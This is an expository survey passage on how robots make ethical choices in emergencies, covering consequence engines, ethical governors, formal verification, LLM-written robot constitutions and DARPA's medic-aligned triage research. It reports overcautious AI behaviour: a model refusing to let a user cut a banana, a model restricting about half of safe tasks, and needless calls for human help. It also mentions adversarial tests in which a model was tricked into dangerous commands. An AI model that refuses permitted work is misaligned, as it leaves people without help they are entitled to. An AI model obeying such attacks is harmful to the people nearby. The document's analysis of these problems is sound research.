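Winfield and colleagues left out any rule for choosing between the two humans, arguing that ethicists should write it. But a robot can stop wavering without deciding whose life matters more. A reader of Winfield's post quoted Isaac Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which a robot facing two equal harms chooses at random and then sticks to its choice. In the 33 runs, Winfield's robot saved 22 of the 66 humans. It would presumably have saved at least 33 if it had followed Asimov's rule.

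When a medical robot switches patients, it can lose more than travel time. If it leaves a tourniquet half-tightened, the first patient may be no safer than before. But triage depends on reassessment, and a robot too reluctant to switch could stay with a stable casualty while another stops breathing. The penalty for switching should therefore depend on what the robot would leave unfinished.

### Why a veto is not enough

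Ronald Arkin and colleagues took a different approach with the ethical governor, a separate component they developed for armed military robots that checks an action before the robot carries it out. The original version tested a proposed lethal action against constraints from international humanitarian law and could only permit or suppress it, as Shim and Arkin recount in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator*.

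A veto of this kind works well when the main danger is something the robot might do, such as shooting someone, because blocking the action prevents the harm. It can also be fast, since it has to check only the proposed action. But a veto replaces an action with inaction, so it protects people only if inaction is safe. For example, a governor that could stop a medical robot from cutting the wrong artery could not make it press on a bleeding wound if the planning software had never proposed that. The consequence engine handles this case better because it includes standing still among the actions whose harm it predicts.

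Shim and Arkin ran into the same limit when they adapted the governor for people with Parkinson's disease. The disease can leave patients with a blank expression, so caregivers may misread how they feel. The robot is meant to step in when either person's dignity is at risk. The new design replaces the single permission with six rules that can each trigger an intervention. One applies when the patient has been silent for too long, where a veto would be useless because there is no action to block.

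*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes an ethical layer that simulates the tasks a robot's controller proposes. If all of them would leave a person too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could intercept the person. The layer simulates these too, then picks the best option using an order of priority based on Asimov's laws of robotics.

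The demonstrations used two Nao humanoid robots, one playing the human and the other the rescuer. The rescuer reconsidered its options about once a second and intercepted the human in each rescue demonstration, even when the human had ordered it to go somewhere else. The layer also ignores differences between options that are both good enough, so small sensor changes have less effect. Small differences still count when both options are bad, so the robot might waver between two people in danger. The demonstrations did not test this case.

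A recent governor for robot arms goes back to stopping. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, use a small language model to estimate from a written description whether a task is unsafe. They calculate a risk score of

0.6 × probability of being unsafe + 0.2 × uncertainty + 0.2 × variance

and move the arm to a safe position if the score reaches a threshold. The variance term is odd, because with two categories the variance is highest when the model is most certain. It therefore adds risk even to tasks that the model is sure are safe. The model classified about 73% of its test descriptions correctly and missed 419 of the 1,285 unsafe ones, or about a third. These tests used text and simulated tasks, so they don't show how well the governor would protect a person next to a real arm. Nor would a single "safe"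 position suit an arm that is holding a blood vessel shut.

### Three ways to meet a deadline

The original consequence engine gives the controller no results until it has tested every action. That is acceptable when it has half a second to test 30 simple actions, but a medical robot may have more options, slower simulations and less time. Engineers have three main ways to address this problem.

**Policies computed beforehand.** Software can work out the best response to each situation in advance and store the answers for the robot to look up. An implanted defibrillator works in much the same way, since doctors set its zones and treatments before an emergency. People can also inspect and debate the stored answers without time pressure. However, the number of situations grows rapidly as measurements are added. Ten measurements with five levels each give about 10 million combinations, which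 a computer can store easily, but 20 give about 95 trillion, so stored policies suit devices with a narrow task.

An **anytime algorithm** gives a robot a usable answer whenever time runs out. The robot starts with a reasonable fallback action and replaces it whenever it finds a better one. Suppose five of the consequence engine's 30 actions would save the person, and the engine tests the actions in random order. After a tenth of a second, it would have tested six actions, with a 70% chance that at least one of them would save the person. The original engine would not have an answer by then.

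Testing the most promising actions first would improve those odds. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a later version of the engine that simulates only a sample of the options. But the order of testing can favour some people over others. If a triage robot always examines treatments for the nearest casualty first and often runs out of time, the nearest casualty will get more help than the robot's stated priorities justify.

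A **verified safety layer** is a small program that can sit between the complicated planning software and the motors. It checks every command against a few fixed limits and substitutes a fallback action if the command breaks a limit or arrives too late. If the layer runs 1,000 times a second, a surgical tool moving at 20 millimetres per second travels only 0.02 millimetres between checks, though it also needs some distance to stop. The layer can be simple enough for engineers to prove that it works, even if nobody can prove much about the planner. It is still a kind of veto, so its fallback action has to suit the task.

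The three methods work well together. A surgical robot could start from a stored plan for sudden bleeding, improve it while time allows, and send every movement through the safety layer.

### What a proof can establish

Testing a robot covers only the situations that the testers try, whereas formal verification aims to cover every situation possible within a precise mathematical model of the system. In model checking, a common method, a program explores every possible run of the model and looks for one that breaks a stated requirement.

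Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the consequence engine in a form that a model checker could analyse. They placed a robot and two people on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The checker could not prove that nobody ever falls in, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the second person. It did prove that a person does not fall in if the robot believes that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them.

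A second checker calculated that, in this model, the first person never falls into the hole and the second falls in about 72% of the time. The difference comes from the robot's first move, which always takes it to the far corner because that is the safe square nearest its goal. A routine navigation rule therefore determined who was left without help. These probabilities are very different from the results with real e-pucks because the grid is much cruder than the physical setup.

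Dennis and colleagues then checked the engine without the grid, using four abstract actions and all 65,536 combinations of the four bad outcomes each action could have. They proved that the engine selects an action that drops a human into the hole only if every other action would do the same. Earlier work by Dennis, Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster had proved a similar result for whole plans. The system never carries out a plan it has identified as unethical if an ethical one is available, and otherwise picks the least unethical plan.

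Bremner and colleagues brought verification closer to a working robot by automatically translating the decision code into a form that the checker could read. When the robot had two options, each proof took less than a minute and covered 1,192 states. With three options, they gave up after a week and succeeded only after assuming that the robot's comparisons are consistent, meaning that if A is better than B and B better than C, then A is better than C. Even then, each proof took about three days and covered 1.7 million states. They consider three options sufficient because the planner generates three, but in the rescue demonstrations the robot compared five: its two original destinations and the three from the planner.

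The assumption about consistency matters in an emergency because, without it, the robot may choose nothing. The checker found a case in which the robot's preferences run in a circle, so no option is best. With the assumption, the checker proved that the robot eventually makes a choice. The proof doesn't set a deadline, so engineers would have to show separately that the choice comes in time.

Proofs about single choices don't rule out wavering. A robot can select an action that it predicts will do the least harm at every update, yet still turn back and forth between two people and save neither. To exclude this, the designers would need to state a requirement about the whole rescue, for example that the robot reaches at least one person whenever it has time.

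Recent work extends what researchers can specify. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes verifying ethical properties throughout an AI system's development, and describes work by Ghosh and Smith that classifies a drone's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden as its surroundings change. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) covers decisions based on risk and discusses validation, which checks whether a machine's behaviour is acceptable and not only whether it matches its specification. For example, the Andersons compared a machine's answers with those of ethicists. If designers give a robot the wrong priorities, it can pass verification but fail validation.

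All these proofs start from what the robot believes. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, only that it acts for the right reasons. A monitor can check some assumptions while the robot is running and warn when they fail, but it can't catch every error in perception.

In 2018, a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) reports that the software had switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and another object. A proof that the car always puts people before objects would not have helped while the software classified her as an object.

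A triage robot could fail in the same way if it mistook a weak pulse for a normal one and passed over a dying patient. Its developers can't use a proof about its choices to work out how often that would happen.

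## Can language models supply moral and social judgement?

The methods described so far require designers to list in advance which facts and duties matter. A robot that scores harm, benefit and autonomy may not account for a deaf casualty who can't hear its questions, or for a bystander who loosens a tourniquet because the patient is screaming. Designers hope that language models can handle such cases without a specific rule for each.

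A large language model learns to predict text from an enormous body of human writing, and so absorbs much of what people have written about manners, roles, injuries and law. A vision-language model also takes in images, so it can apply that knowledge to the scene in front of a robot. It can also follow rules in ordinary language, so a designer can now paste Asimov's laws into its instructions. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall that roboticists in 2009 thought these laws impossible to program because they were in English.

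### Planner, judge or author

A language model can serve as the robot's planner. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that talks with people, watches video and breaks a task into steps. It passes each step to a second model that controls the robot's movements. The gallbladder robot SRT-H divides its work in a similar way. Letting the planner control the motors directly can be unsafe. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes an evaluation in which a leading model controlled a robot's gripper directly, until unsafe actions damaged the hardware and halted the tests.

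A model can instead judge actions that another system proposes. Sermanet and colleagues tested this on seven driving situations in which an attacker had already tricked the main model into a dangerous command, such as hitting a pedestrian. With no added rules or special prompting, the second model caught 71% of the dangerous commands. With the best rules it caught all of them, but seven situations is a very small sample. Like Arkin's original governor, a model used this way can only block actions. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) finds the same weakness in newer guardrails.

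The third role for a language model is to write rules before the robot enters service. The model then has hours instead of seconds to work, and people can correct its draft. The rules are still a choice about values made during design, even though a machine wrote the first version.

### Robot constitutions

Sermanet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, call a list of such rules a robot constitution. They generated theirs from pictures of danger:

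1. They took a random frame from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks in homes and offices.
2. A vision-language model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made it.
3. The first model wrote several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each. It also wrote rules against the bad ones, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.
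4. A merging program went through the rules and kept each new one only if the constitution did not already cover it and it caused no ethical conflict.

A model can also amend the rules by repeatedly generating a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result and rewriting the rule to cover it. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, so a robot that took it literally might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. The amended rule requires the robot to minimise harm. This permits the surgery, but the robot must now weigh the harms itself, which the rule was supposed to settle.

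The researchers built the ASIMOV benchmark to test the constitutions. One part uses the altered pictures, and another starts from injury reports from the emergency departments of about 100 American hospitals. A model turned each report into a scenario with safer and riskier actions, such as standing on the edge of a chair to reach a high shelf. It could also make a question harder by adding a fact that should reverse the answer. Human volunteers or raters then marked whether an instruction was undesirable. A tested model's alignment score is the share of cases in which its answers matched theirs.

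The researchers also tested each constitution in an adversary mode, in which they told the model to treat good as bad but still obey its constitution. All the scores below come from one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Rules | Length in characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Hippocratic Oath | 1,860 | 85.6% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
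| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 after five rounds of amendment | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Amending the 32 rules therefore raised their average score from 68.7% to 80.6%, but more of that gain came from adversary mode than from normal mode. In normal mode, the model scored lower with the original rules than with no rules, and only about three percentage points higher with the amended rules than with none. Even that comparison is rough, because the model without rules classified instructions by whether they were undesirable, while the others classified them by whether they broke the constitution. The three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3% in normal mode, almost as much as 34,000 characters of amended rules. The model evidently supplied most of the judgement itself,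 and the long constitutions helped mainly by protecting against a model with corrupted values.

Some of the generated rules would be dangerous in an emergency. One requires the robot to "obtain consent before performing any actions", but an unconscious casualty cannot consent. Another forbids it from touching door handles without adult supervision. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let a user cut a banana because its rules protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues don't recommend their constitutions for real use, and they want people to review and edit the rules for each setting.

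### Recognising danger and responding to it

The successor benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, comes closer to what a robot has to do. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov et al., 2025) used it to test the leading models of September 2025. The three largest models picked the most likely type of injury from a written scenario 92% of the time on average. The best scores were lower for judging the effect of an action (74%) and how severe an injury would be after that action (66%). Models also did worse on video than on text. When asked to point to objects a robot could handle within its physical limits, such as a maximum load, even the best model broke the limits in more than a third of cases.

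Google released its newest robot models in July 2026. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planner refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is uncertain. The new planner can also stop a humanoid robot when a person comes near. Stopping is a sensible default in a warehouse, but a medical robot has to approach and touch people. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits using the model for safety-critical work and gives healthcare as an example.

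*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the most demanding recent test, a benchmark with 1,092 tasks that each show a single image and 540 that show a sequence of images. The single-image tasks often reuse an image with a different instruction. In every task, the model can proceed, refuse, ask a question or proceed with precautions, and in the sequences it can also recover from a failure or call a human. It passes only if it picks the right response, identifies the danger and proposes a workable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of 16 existing models, with 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences.

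Claude's mistakes were mostly on the side of caution. It never agreed to a harmful request, but it restricted 49% of the image tasks that were safe to carry out. It also called a human in 22% of the failures from which the robot could have recovered alone. This caution is a nuisance in an ordinary home, but during a cardiac arrest, an unnecessary call reduces the patient's chance of rescue by about a tenth if the human takes a minute to respond.

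Safety training can make a model more likely to call a human needlessly. When Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 examples, its score on sequences rose from 13% to 27%, but the share of recoverable failures that it handed to a human rose from 7% to 56%. A test for emergency robots would need to penalise each needless call according to how long the human takes to answer. The scenes in this benchmark are also computer-generated, and the models never had to carry out their proposals.

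### Are the moral choices stable, and whose are they?

A robot that recognises every danger in a scene may still have to decide whom to help. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) examined how models get from a moral judgement to such a decision. Their cases, taken from earlier studies of human participants, describe two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations.

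Models and people agreed almost exactly on whether patients with harmful habits were responsible for their behaviour (4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale), but they disagreed about whether this should affect who gets a kidney. Among the human participants, 67.6% gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit. Models with extended reasoning did so in 9.4% of their choices, and models without it in 24.7%. Most models chose at random instead, and they rated allocation by past behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale).

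Hosseini and colleagues call this a gap between judgement and consequence, but it does not show that the models chose badly, because triage does not rank patients by blame. When two casualties are equally urgent and equally likely to benefit, a random choice is quick and treats them equally. It would also have stopped Winfield's robot from wavering. The danger is that a doctor who sees that the model's judgements about responsibility match their own may wrongly assume that its choice of who gets the kidney will match too.

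The exceptions are more worrying for a hospital. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the habit, while GPT-5.4 mini chose the patient with it about 20% of the time. A manufacturer that replaced one model with another in a routine update could change who gets treated without anyone deciding to.

Rewording a question can also alter a model's reasoning. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) tested three fairly small open models on four scenarios, each framed in three ways for each of three ethical theories, for a total of 36 prompts. The researchers translated the models' answers into logical statements and looked for conflicts between answers under the same theory.

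The paper's headline figure of 78% comes from a single scenario, about lying to a dying mother with dementia to spare her grief, where seven of the nine pairs of answers conflicted under prompts about duty. Across all four scenarios, the figure was 25%. For prompts about consequences, the paper gives an average of 22%, although the entries in its table average 19%.

Even these rates may overstate the problem. One prompt about the mother criticises lying to her and another criticises telling her the truth, so "Is this morally correct?" refers to a different act in each. In the worked example, the researchers count a conflict because one answer rests on motives and consequences and the other on a duty to weigh honesty against harm, though both answers lean towards sparing her. The study is a good reason to test a robot with reworded reports of the same emergency, but it doesn't show how often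 the robot's action would change.

A model might also be consistent but apply values that its users don't share. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) asked four models whom a robot should help first. Their nine scenarios set many people against few, young against old, and high status against low. In one, a robot has a single respirator after a laboratory accident and must choose between a younger and an older student. In another, a robot evacuating a hotel can rescue either three wheelchair users or one.

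The researchers ran every scenario in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. They used four styles of prompt and 100 repetitions, which produced 57,600 decisions. They checked whether the models' choices ranked the countries in the same order as people's choices did in the Moral Machine experiment, a worldwide online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare.

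The models tracked these differences poorly, and did nearly twice as well in the Western languages as in Chinese and Japanese. They often favoured the larger group so uniformly that differences between countries disappeared. Prompting with contrasting examples from different cultures helped most consistently, while prompting only for reasoning sometimes made the results worse. Because each country appeared in only one language, the audit can't separate the effects of language and country.

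A closer match with the survey responses would not always be an improvement. Survey participants in all four countries preferred, on balance, to spare people of higher status, but a hospital should not want its robot to treat a chief executive before a homeless patient because of their status. Ng and Kasneci use the survey to describe preferences, not to set a moral standard. Their audit can reveal an unintended priority, but people still have to decide which priority is right.

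### Seconds, repeats and blurred pictures

In an emergency, a good answer also has to arrive in time. Hansen and Xu report that the Gemini planner identifies when key events happen, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. In that time, the surgical tool from the earlier examples would travel 19 millimetres. Such a model is therefore better suited to choosing the next patient than to stopping a blade. Stopping a blade still requires a fast safety layer beneath the model.

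The usual ways of improving a model's judgement also take time. Jindal and colleagues found that all the models they tested followed safety limits better when they reasoned for longer, and that smaller, faster models generally scored lower. A 300,000-character constitution adds delay too. Access to a model can also depend on an internet connection. Google offers the planner over the internet, while a separate model that runs on the robot controls movement. If a robot that relied on both lost its connection, it could still move but would have no planner to direct its actions.

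Language models can also give different answers to the same question, because they usually pick each word partly at random. Hosseini and colleagues ran each case in ten separate sessions per model, and individual models often gave their most common answer in the majority of trials. But a robot in an emergency would act on a single run, which could produce one of the less common answers.

A robot could ask the model three times, in parallel, and follow the majority. If each answer were independently right 90% of the time, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. But voting only reduces random errors. If the model misreads the picture the same way on every run, the majority answer will be wrong too.

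Misreadings of this kind are common. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses in models tested on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. The errors in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) include mistaking one person or role for another, and assuming that objects that overlap in a flat picture are lined up in space. Letting the models work as agents reduced errors of the first kind by 19% but barely changed the second. A rescue robot could mistake a bystander for a medic and follow their instructions, or conclude that a tourniquet lying in front of a leg was around it.

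After a bad decision, investigators will want to know why the robot made it. A language model can write a fluent explanation, but that explanation is also generated text and may not describe what caused the choice. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes an agent that discussed obstacles in its written reasoning but ignored them in its plans. In MedEthEx, by contrast, the rule that produces the advice also explains it.

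Changing a fact and running the case again gives better evidence of what influenced a model's choice than reading its stated reasoning. Hosseini and colleagues did both. In the written reasoning, most of the models that held a patient responsible but chose at random had acknowledged the responsibility and then rejected it as an unfair basis for choosing. The researchers also varied whether the patient could have known about the health risk. Models without extended reasoning chose the other patient 37% of the time when the patient knew the risk, and 13% when the patient had no access to the information. The difference shows that this fact influenced the choice, whatever the models wrote about it. After an accident, investigators could rerun a robot's decision with changed facts if the robot had saved its images, its instructions and the exact version of the model.

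### Compared with whom?

People are inconsistent too. Hosseini and colleagues cite studies of kidney allocation in which individuals' answers varied widely and were unstable. A tired medic with several casualties may well do worse than those participants, so it would be unfair to reject a robot only because its answers are sometimes inconsistent.

Still, a hundred robots running the same model could all misread the same kind of scene, whereas a hundred medics are likely to have different weaknesses, and one may notice what another missed. The robots could also all receive the correction once somebody found the fault, which is much harder to arrange with medics.

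Cui and colleagues provide a partial comparison between models and people. Three additional experts labelled 320 of the benchmark's examples, and their majority vote matched the reference response in 94% of the single-image tasks and 92% of the sequence tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 picked the right type of response about 72% of the time on the full set. The gap is large, but the experts were robotics specialists who voted as a group and had no injured person in front of them.

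A fair test would give medics and robots the same emergencies, with the same camera images and deadline, and count late answers as failures. Both would repeat the cases weeks later, with the wording and irrelevant details changed. Researchers would compare how much harm each group's errors cause in cases where experts agree on the right action, and how often each group contradicts itself in cases where experts disagree. Distinguishing a 20% rate of self-contradiction from a 10% rate would take about 200 repeated cases per group. For each theory, Nokhiz and colleagues had only three pairs of answers per model and scenario.

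The test should also include a medic who follows a simple written protocol, since a hospital could adopt such a protocol without buying a robot. If the robot caused no more harm than that medic and contradicted itself no more often, its inconsistency would no longer be a good reason to prefer a person. That reason would still apply in emergencies if the robot needed written descriptions or unlimited time to do this well.

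## Can a machine be set to triage as a trusted medic would?

Researchers can compare a robot's choices with those of good medics only if the medics broadly agree on what to do, and in triage they often don't. Two experienced medics may agree about the casualties' injuries and still treat people in a different order. To build machines that can adapt to such disagreement, researchers in DARPA's In the Moment programme measure how a particular medic tends to decide, then set the machine to decide the same way.

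DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) defines a difficult decision as one in which trusted decision-makers disagree, no correct answer exists, and uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values complicate the choice. For the programme, Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology develop ways to measure people, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the machines, and CACI tests whether people will delegate to them.

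*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm. Turek, who managed the programme when the teams began work, expected it to support automated decisions that humans could choose to override. DARPA's *SBIR*, an August 2025 call for research proposals, goes further and refers to "human off the loop" algorithms.

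### What the programme measures

A decision-maker attribute is a measurable tendency in how someone decides. McVay, de Visser and colleagues define four such attributes in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a 2026 presentation of the programme's results.

| Attribute | What it measures | What a medic with a high score might do |
|---|---|---|
| Merit focus | How far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation | Treat an injured bystander before the driver who caused the crash |
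| Affiliation focus | How far someone ranks patients by their ties to the medic's own unit | Treat a comrade before an equally injured stranger |
| Personal safety | How far someone puts their own safety first when there is danger | Wait for the shooting to stop before going to a casualty |
| Search or stay | How far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the current ones | Leave a patient to search the next building |

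The programme's teams have used other attributes, including risk aversion, following protocol and concern for a survivor's quality of life. DARPA's 2025 call still listed the claim that such attributes can be identified and measured as a hypothesis to validate. The four in the table are therefore a provisional selection, and a medic's order of treatment may depend on something they leave out.

### From a medic's answers to a machine's choice

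*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how Soar Technology's team measured the way people make decisions. The team wrote scenarios in which a combat medic faces a series of events, and asked people at several points what the medic should do. Each question forces a trade-off, for example between treating one severely injured patient and treating several moderately injured ones who are more likely to survive. Someone who keeps choosing the larger group gets a high score for trying to save the most lives.

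A single answer reveals little about a person. The team's early analyses suggested that an accurate profile needed 30 to 50 questions per scenario. The team asked fewer and used statistics to estimate how often each person would lean one way or the other. Each profile is a spread of likely choices, so it can distinguish a medic who always compromises from one who swings between extremes, even if their averages are the same.

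The machine then needs a way to match the profile. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, describe Kitware's method, which they call few-shot comparative regression:

1. A language model receives the scenario, the options, a definition of one attribute and five similar cases that already have scores.
2. It writes out its reasoning and gives every option a score from 0 to 1 for that attribute. The software repeats this for each attribute, and can average several runs.
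3. A simple formula measures how far each option's scores are from the medic's target scores, and the machine picks the nearest option.

"Few-shot" refers to the handful of examples, "comparative" to scoring the options side by side, and "regression" to predicting a number. If an option has scores s₁ and s₂ and the medic's targets are t₁ and t₂, the distance is

√((s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)²)

Adams and colleagues use the language model to judge the options but not to choose between them, because language models have their own preferences, which can distort a direct choice.

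*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a setting can change a triage decision. In one case, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are more serious. An ordinary language model chose to treat the thief first because of his injuries. The researchers then instructed the model to favour "high moral desert", an earlier name for something close to merit focus. It chose to treat the person who had tried to stop the thief first, on the grounds that this person had more "moral merit".

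That demonstration relied on instructions alone, but the distance formula can produce the same reversal. Suppose the language model gives "thief first" a merit score of 0.1 and "other person first" a score of 0.9. For a medic with a target of 0.2, the distances are 0.1 and 0.7, so the machine treats the thief first. For a medic with a target of 0.8, they are 0.7 and 0.1, so it treats the other person first. With these invented scores, any target above 0.5 leads to the same choice, so a medic who only slightly favours the blameless gets a machine that always treats the blameless person first in this case.

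Now suppose the thief belongs to the medic's own unit. "Thief first" scores 0.1 for merit and 0.9 for affiliation, and "other person first" scores 0.9 for merit and 0.1 for affiliation.

| Medic's targets (merit, affiliation) | Distance to "thief first" | Distance to "other person first" | Machine treats first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.32 | Other person |
| 0.6, 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.85 | Thief |
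| 0.2, 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.70 | Other person |

The last medic cares little about blame or unit membership and would presumably treat the thief first because he is more badly hurt. The machine treats the other patient first, because its formula counts treating a comrade as favouritism and does not include injuries. A careful language model might avoid the mistake by giving "thief first" a low affiliation score, since his injuries justify the choice. Designers could also add urgency as an attribute. Kitware has since added a step that estimates how relevant each attribute is to the case, which might also help.

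### How closely do machines follow a target?

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) introduced the triage dataset that the later work started from. It contains 62 written scenarios covering six attributes: following protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing to care for current patients, moral desert and utilitarianism (saving the most people). Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled each answer as high or low on an attribute, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. A machine's accuracy is the share of scenarios in which it picks the answer that matches its target.

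Hu and colleagues described the target attribute in the model's instructions. They then asked the model for five answers under the desired setting and five under the opposite one. Each of the first five counted as a vote for the option it chose, and each of the others as a vote against. With this method, Llama 2 13B, the best model they tested, went from about 50% accuracy to 83% on high targets and 86% on low ones. Falcon 7B stayed below 50% even with this method.

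Using instructions alone, Ravichandran and colleagues got average accuracies of 66% to 75% from four newer models. Kaleido, a model other researchers had trained to judge whether an action supports or opposes a given value, reached 81% to 83%. It scored 100% for following protocol, but only three scenarios test that attribute.

In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found frequent alignment errors in the original scenarios' labels, so they revised the scenarios and expanded the set to 200 human-checked cases. In their method, the model lists the facts that bear on each option, discards the irrelevant ones, weights the rest by importance and adds them up. GPT-4o averaged 79% with this method, scoring 91% on high targets but 68% on low ones. Low targets matter in triage because a medic who ignores blame has a low score for merit.

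Adams and colleagues tested few-shot comparative regression on moral questions from an online forum and on ratings of chatbot answers, not on triage. Its average accuracy ranged from about 55% to 68%, compared with about 50% for random choice. Replacing a small model with one more than 20 times larger raised accuracy on the chatbot ratings from 59% to 68%, but on the moral questions only from 58% to 59%. The method is slower than the alternatives because it needs a separate request for each attribute. Once the attributes are scored, however, the machine can switch to another medic's targets without running the language model again.

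The models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may follow a target much more closely. But better models would not settle whether the labels are right, because the accuracy figures measure how often a machine agrees with the researchers about what a high-merit choice looks like, not whether a medic would make that choice.

### Do medics trust a machine that decides as they do?

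To test this, McVay and colleagues recruited 75 military medical staff, 52 of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and an Army division in Hawaii. Their main results cover 64 of the 75. Each participant responded to scenarios that measured their attributes. The researchers then showed them decisions by a machine set close to their profile, a machine set far from it and a baseline machine not set to any profile, and asked how much they trusted each one.

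People trusted a machine more when its decisions were closer to their own. The correlation was 0.22 when the machine matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several. These correlations are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002 and p < 0.001, respectively), but they are weak. Alignment between a person's decisions and the machine's accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust (0.22² ≈ 0.05). If both measures follow bell curves, people would place above-average trust in a machine with above-average alignment about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

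The result for delegation looks much stronger. When participants had to choose between the aligned machine and the baseline, they picked the aligned one 85% of the time. This matches the goal that Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* gives for the programme's second phase, up from 60% in the first. The odds of preferring the aligned machine rose by a factor of 2.75 for each one-unit increase in alignment.

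A weak correlation and a large majority are compatible because a forced choice records which machine people prefer but not by how much. If every medic trusted the aligned machine slightly more, all of them would choose it, even if none would let either machine triage a patient. The choice also leaves out what a medic might do in practice, such as keeping the decision, passing it to a colleague or delegating it only with a veto. The alternative was an unadjusted language model, so the 85% doesn't show that medics would prefer the aligned machine to another medic or a written protocol.

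Earlier tests gave mixed results. Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust among 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics. After they made the scenarios clearer, alignment predicted trust and delegation for decisions about saving the most lives, but not for decisions about quality of life. They then recalculated the scores with a new method and found the link for both. Because they developed that method after seeing the first results, it needed testing on new data. McVay and colleagues' results support the general idea, though with different attributes.

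Cohn and colleagues did not tell participants whether a human or a machine had made the decisions. This helps isolate the effect of the decisions themselves, but it also means the ratings don't show how medics would feel about handing a patient to a machine.

People may trust whoever agrees with them, whether or not they have the medical expertise to judge the decision. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, gave triage scenarios to 263 civilians with no medical training. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 among participants from a paid online platform and 0.15 among those from Reddit, similar to the figures for military medics.

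Smith and colleagues also tested whether explanations increase trust, and concluded that they helped most when people already agreed with the machine. But their regression doesn't support this. Its estimates suggest that explanations mattered slightly more to people who disagreed, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Answers to written questions may not predict what a medic does with casualties all around, so McVay and colleagues tested the link in virtual-reality triage scenes, where participants could move and act more freely. The attribute scores predicted the order in which people treated patients, whom they evacuated, how they tagged casualties, how close they went and how they responded to a threat. The presentation lists these effects without giving their size. They are evidence that the questions measure something real about the medic, but the study did not test whether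 a machine could reproduce the medic's behaviour in a changing scene.

DARPA originally planned for the second phase to focus on triage in mass-casualty events. Since April 2025, the phase has also included cyber defence, where a machine must trade off keeping data secret, keeping it accurate and keeping systems running. Loyalty to a unit has no obvious counterpart in a computer network, so the programme would keep its method of measuring and matching people but would have to find and validate new attributes.

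### Favouring the blameless or one's own unit

The main ethical objection is that the machine may copy preferences that conflict with impartial triage, which ranks patients by medical need and chance of benefit. The First Geneva Convention, which protects wounded soldiers, allows only urgent medical reasons to determine who receives treatment first. A machine with a high affiliation score would favour its own side's wounded, and one with a high merit score would punish patients by making them wait.

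Ordinary triage would treat the thief first because he has the more serious injuries, even though the case is supposed to have no right answer. Some medics may disagree, but their disagreement alone doesn't make both choices acceptable, just as a dispute among doctors about whether to treat foreigners wouldn't make nationality a medical criterion.

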